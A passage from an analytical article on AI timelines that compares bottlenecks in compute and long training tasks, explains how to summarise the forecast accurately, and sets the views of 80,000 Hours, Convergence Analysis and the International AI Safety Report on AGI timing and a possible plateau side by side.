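| First shortage | None found among the inputs that anyone can measure | Chips, around the end of 2028 |
| Delay | None expected; about four months if growth in all inputs halves in January 2027 | 9 to 19 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year; 2 to 7.6 years if 1.5-fold |
| Untested | Whether developers have enough examples of month-long work | The same for year-long work, and whether AI can take over research |
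| What would change the finding | Horizons that stop rising at about a week while shorter tasks keep improving | Faster growth in chip production, or a year of steady algorithmic progress with flat compute |

An accurate summary of the right-hand column is that if the horizon doubles every seven months until chips run short at the end of 2028, the shortage delays this forecast by nine months to about eight years, depending on chip production and on how much algorithmic progress needs compute. Leaving out either condition would make the range look like uncertainty about everything. "AI will hit a compute wall in 2028" would be a poor summary, because compute keeps growing after that date, only more slowly.

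The left-hand column carries the opposite risk. "The forecast passes" suggests that somebody has confirmed the supply of every input, but nobody has counted the long training tasks. It is more accurate to write that no measured input runs short before mid-2027 and that the supply of those tasks is untested.

The analyst should also compare the delay with the error in the starting point. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by five months at a four-month doubling time and by more than eight at a seven-month one. The four-month delay in the left-hand column is within that error, and the nine-month delay in the right-hand column barely exceeds it. Neither delay would be visible in the dates on which models actually reach these milestones, though a delay of several years would be.

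Finally, the summary should keep the milestone that the forecaster chose, and not present a verdict about coding tasks with clear answers as one about AGI. Success on METR's month-long tasks does not mean that AI can do a month of any job. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

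### What others have concluded

80,000 Hours concludes that either AI reaches AGI by around 2030 or progress slows markedly, because investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at their present rates much beyond then. It expects the outcome to be decided between 2028 and 2032, by whether AI is then earning enough to pay for its own expansion and contributing enough to replace scarce researchers.

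80,000 Hours' estimates of the slowdown fit the table for 2032 quite well. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, it expects two years' worth of progress to take three to five years, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically. The formula above gives 3.3 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 6.8 if it slows in proportion to compute growth.

The two branches are a simplification, as 80,000 Hours admits. Its scenarios include a middle path, in which progress slows from about 2029 but AI still automates coding in the early 2030s. If there is no major pause, its very rough probabilities are 40% for AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for the middle path before 2036, and 30% for everything else. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. On these numbers, a marked slowdown would still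 lead to AGI in the 2030s about half the time.

The optimistic branch depends heavily on revenue. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled annually for over four years. Another four years at that rate would bring it to around $10 trillion, enough to pay for far larger data centres. But 80,000 Hours also says that if AI remains poor at long, ill-defined work, companies will eventually have automated all the tasks it does well. Revenue would then stop growing, and investment in the next generation would become harder to justify.

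Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, put more weight on alternatives in 2025, arguing that a compute bottleneck would still leave other routes to AI that transforms society by 2035. Its view differs from that of 80,000 Hours on whether those routes need rapidly growing compute. If slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, as 80,000 Hours expects, a chip shortage limits many of the alternatives too. The gap between the right and left columns of the 2032 table roughly measures this disagreement. It is eleven months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but more than five years if it grows 1.5-fold.

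The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more cautious than either, and allows for anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an earlier article about an update to the previous edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who were among the people behind the series, judged further improvement more likely than a plateau. They noted that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, which suggested that researchers had more techniques left to discover. The inference is reasonable, though part of those gains came from the one-off expansion of reinforcement learning.

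The Safety Report and 80,000 Hours differ on the link between inputs and abilities. 80,000 Hours expects rapid progress for at least the next two years unless there is a collective decision to slow down or a major economic disruption. The inputs are set to grow until 2028, and it thinks researchers will keep finding new ways to use them, as they did in 2024. A plateau before 2028 is possible only if researchers stop finding new ways and abundant compute stops producing much improvement, just as passenger aircraft stopped getting much faster. Results from models trained with much more compute can settle this, unlike supply figures, and METR's latest time horizons favour 80,000 Hours so far.

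Convergence Analysis and the Safety Report differ on whether the routes to advanced AI could all fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that three routes each have a 30% chance of success by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. If all three depend on the same thing, such as cheap compute or a way to train AI on work that is hard to score, the chance may be no higher than 30%. A long list of routes is therefore weak evidence against a plateau until someone has checked what the routes have in common.
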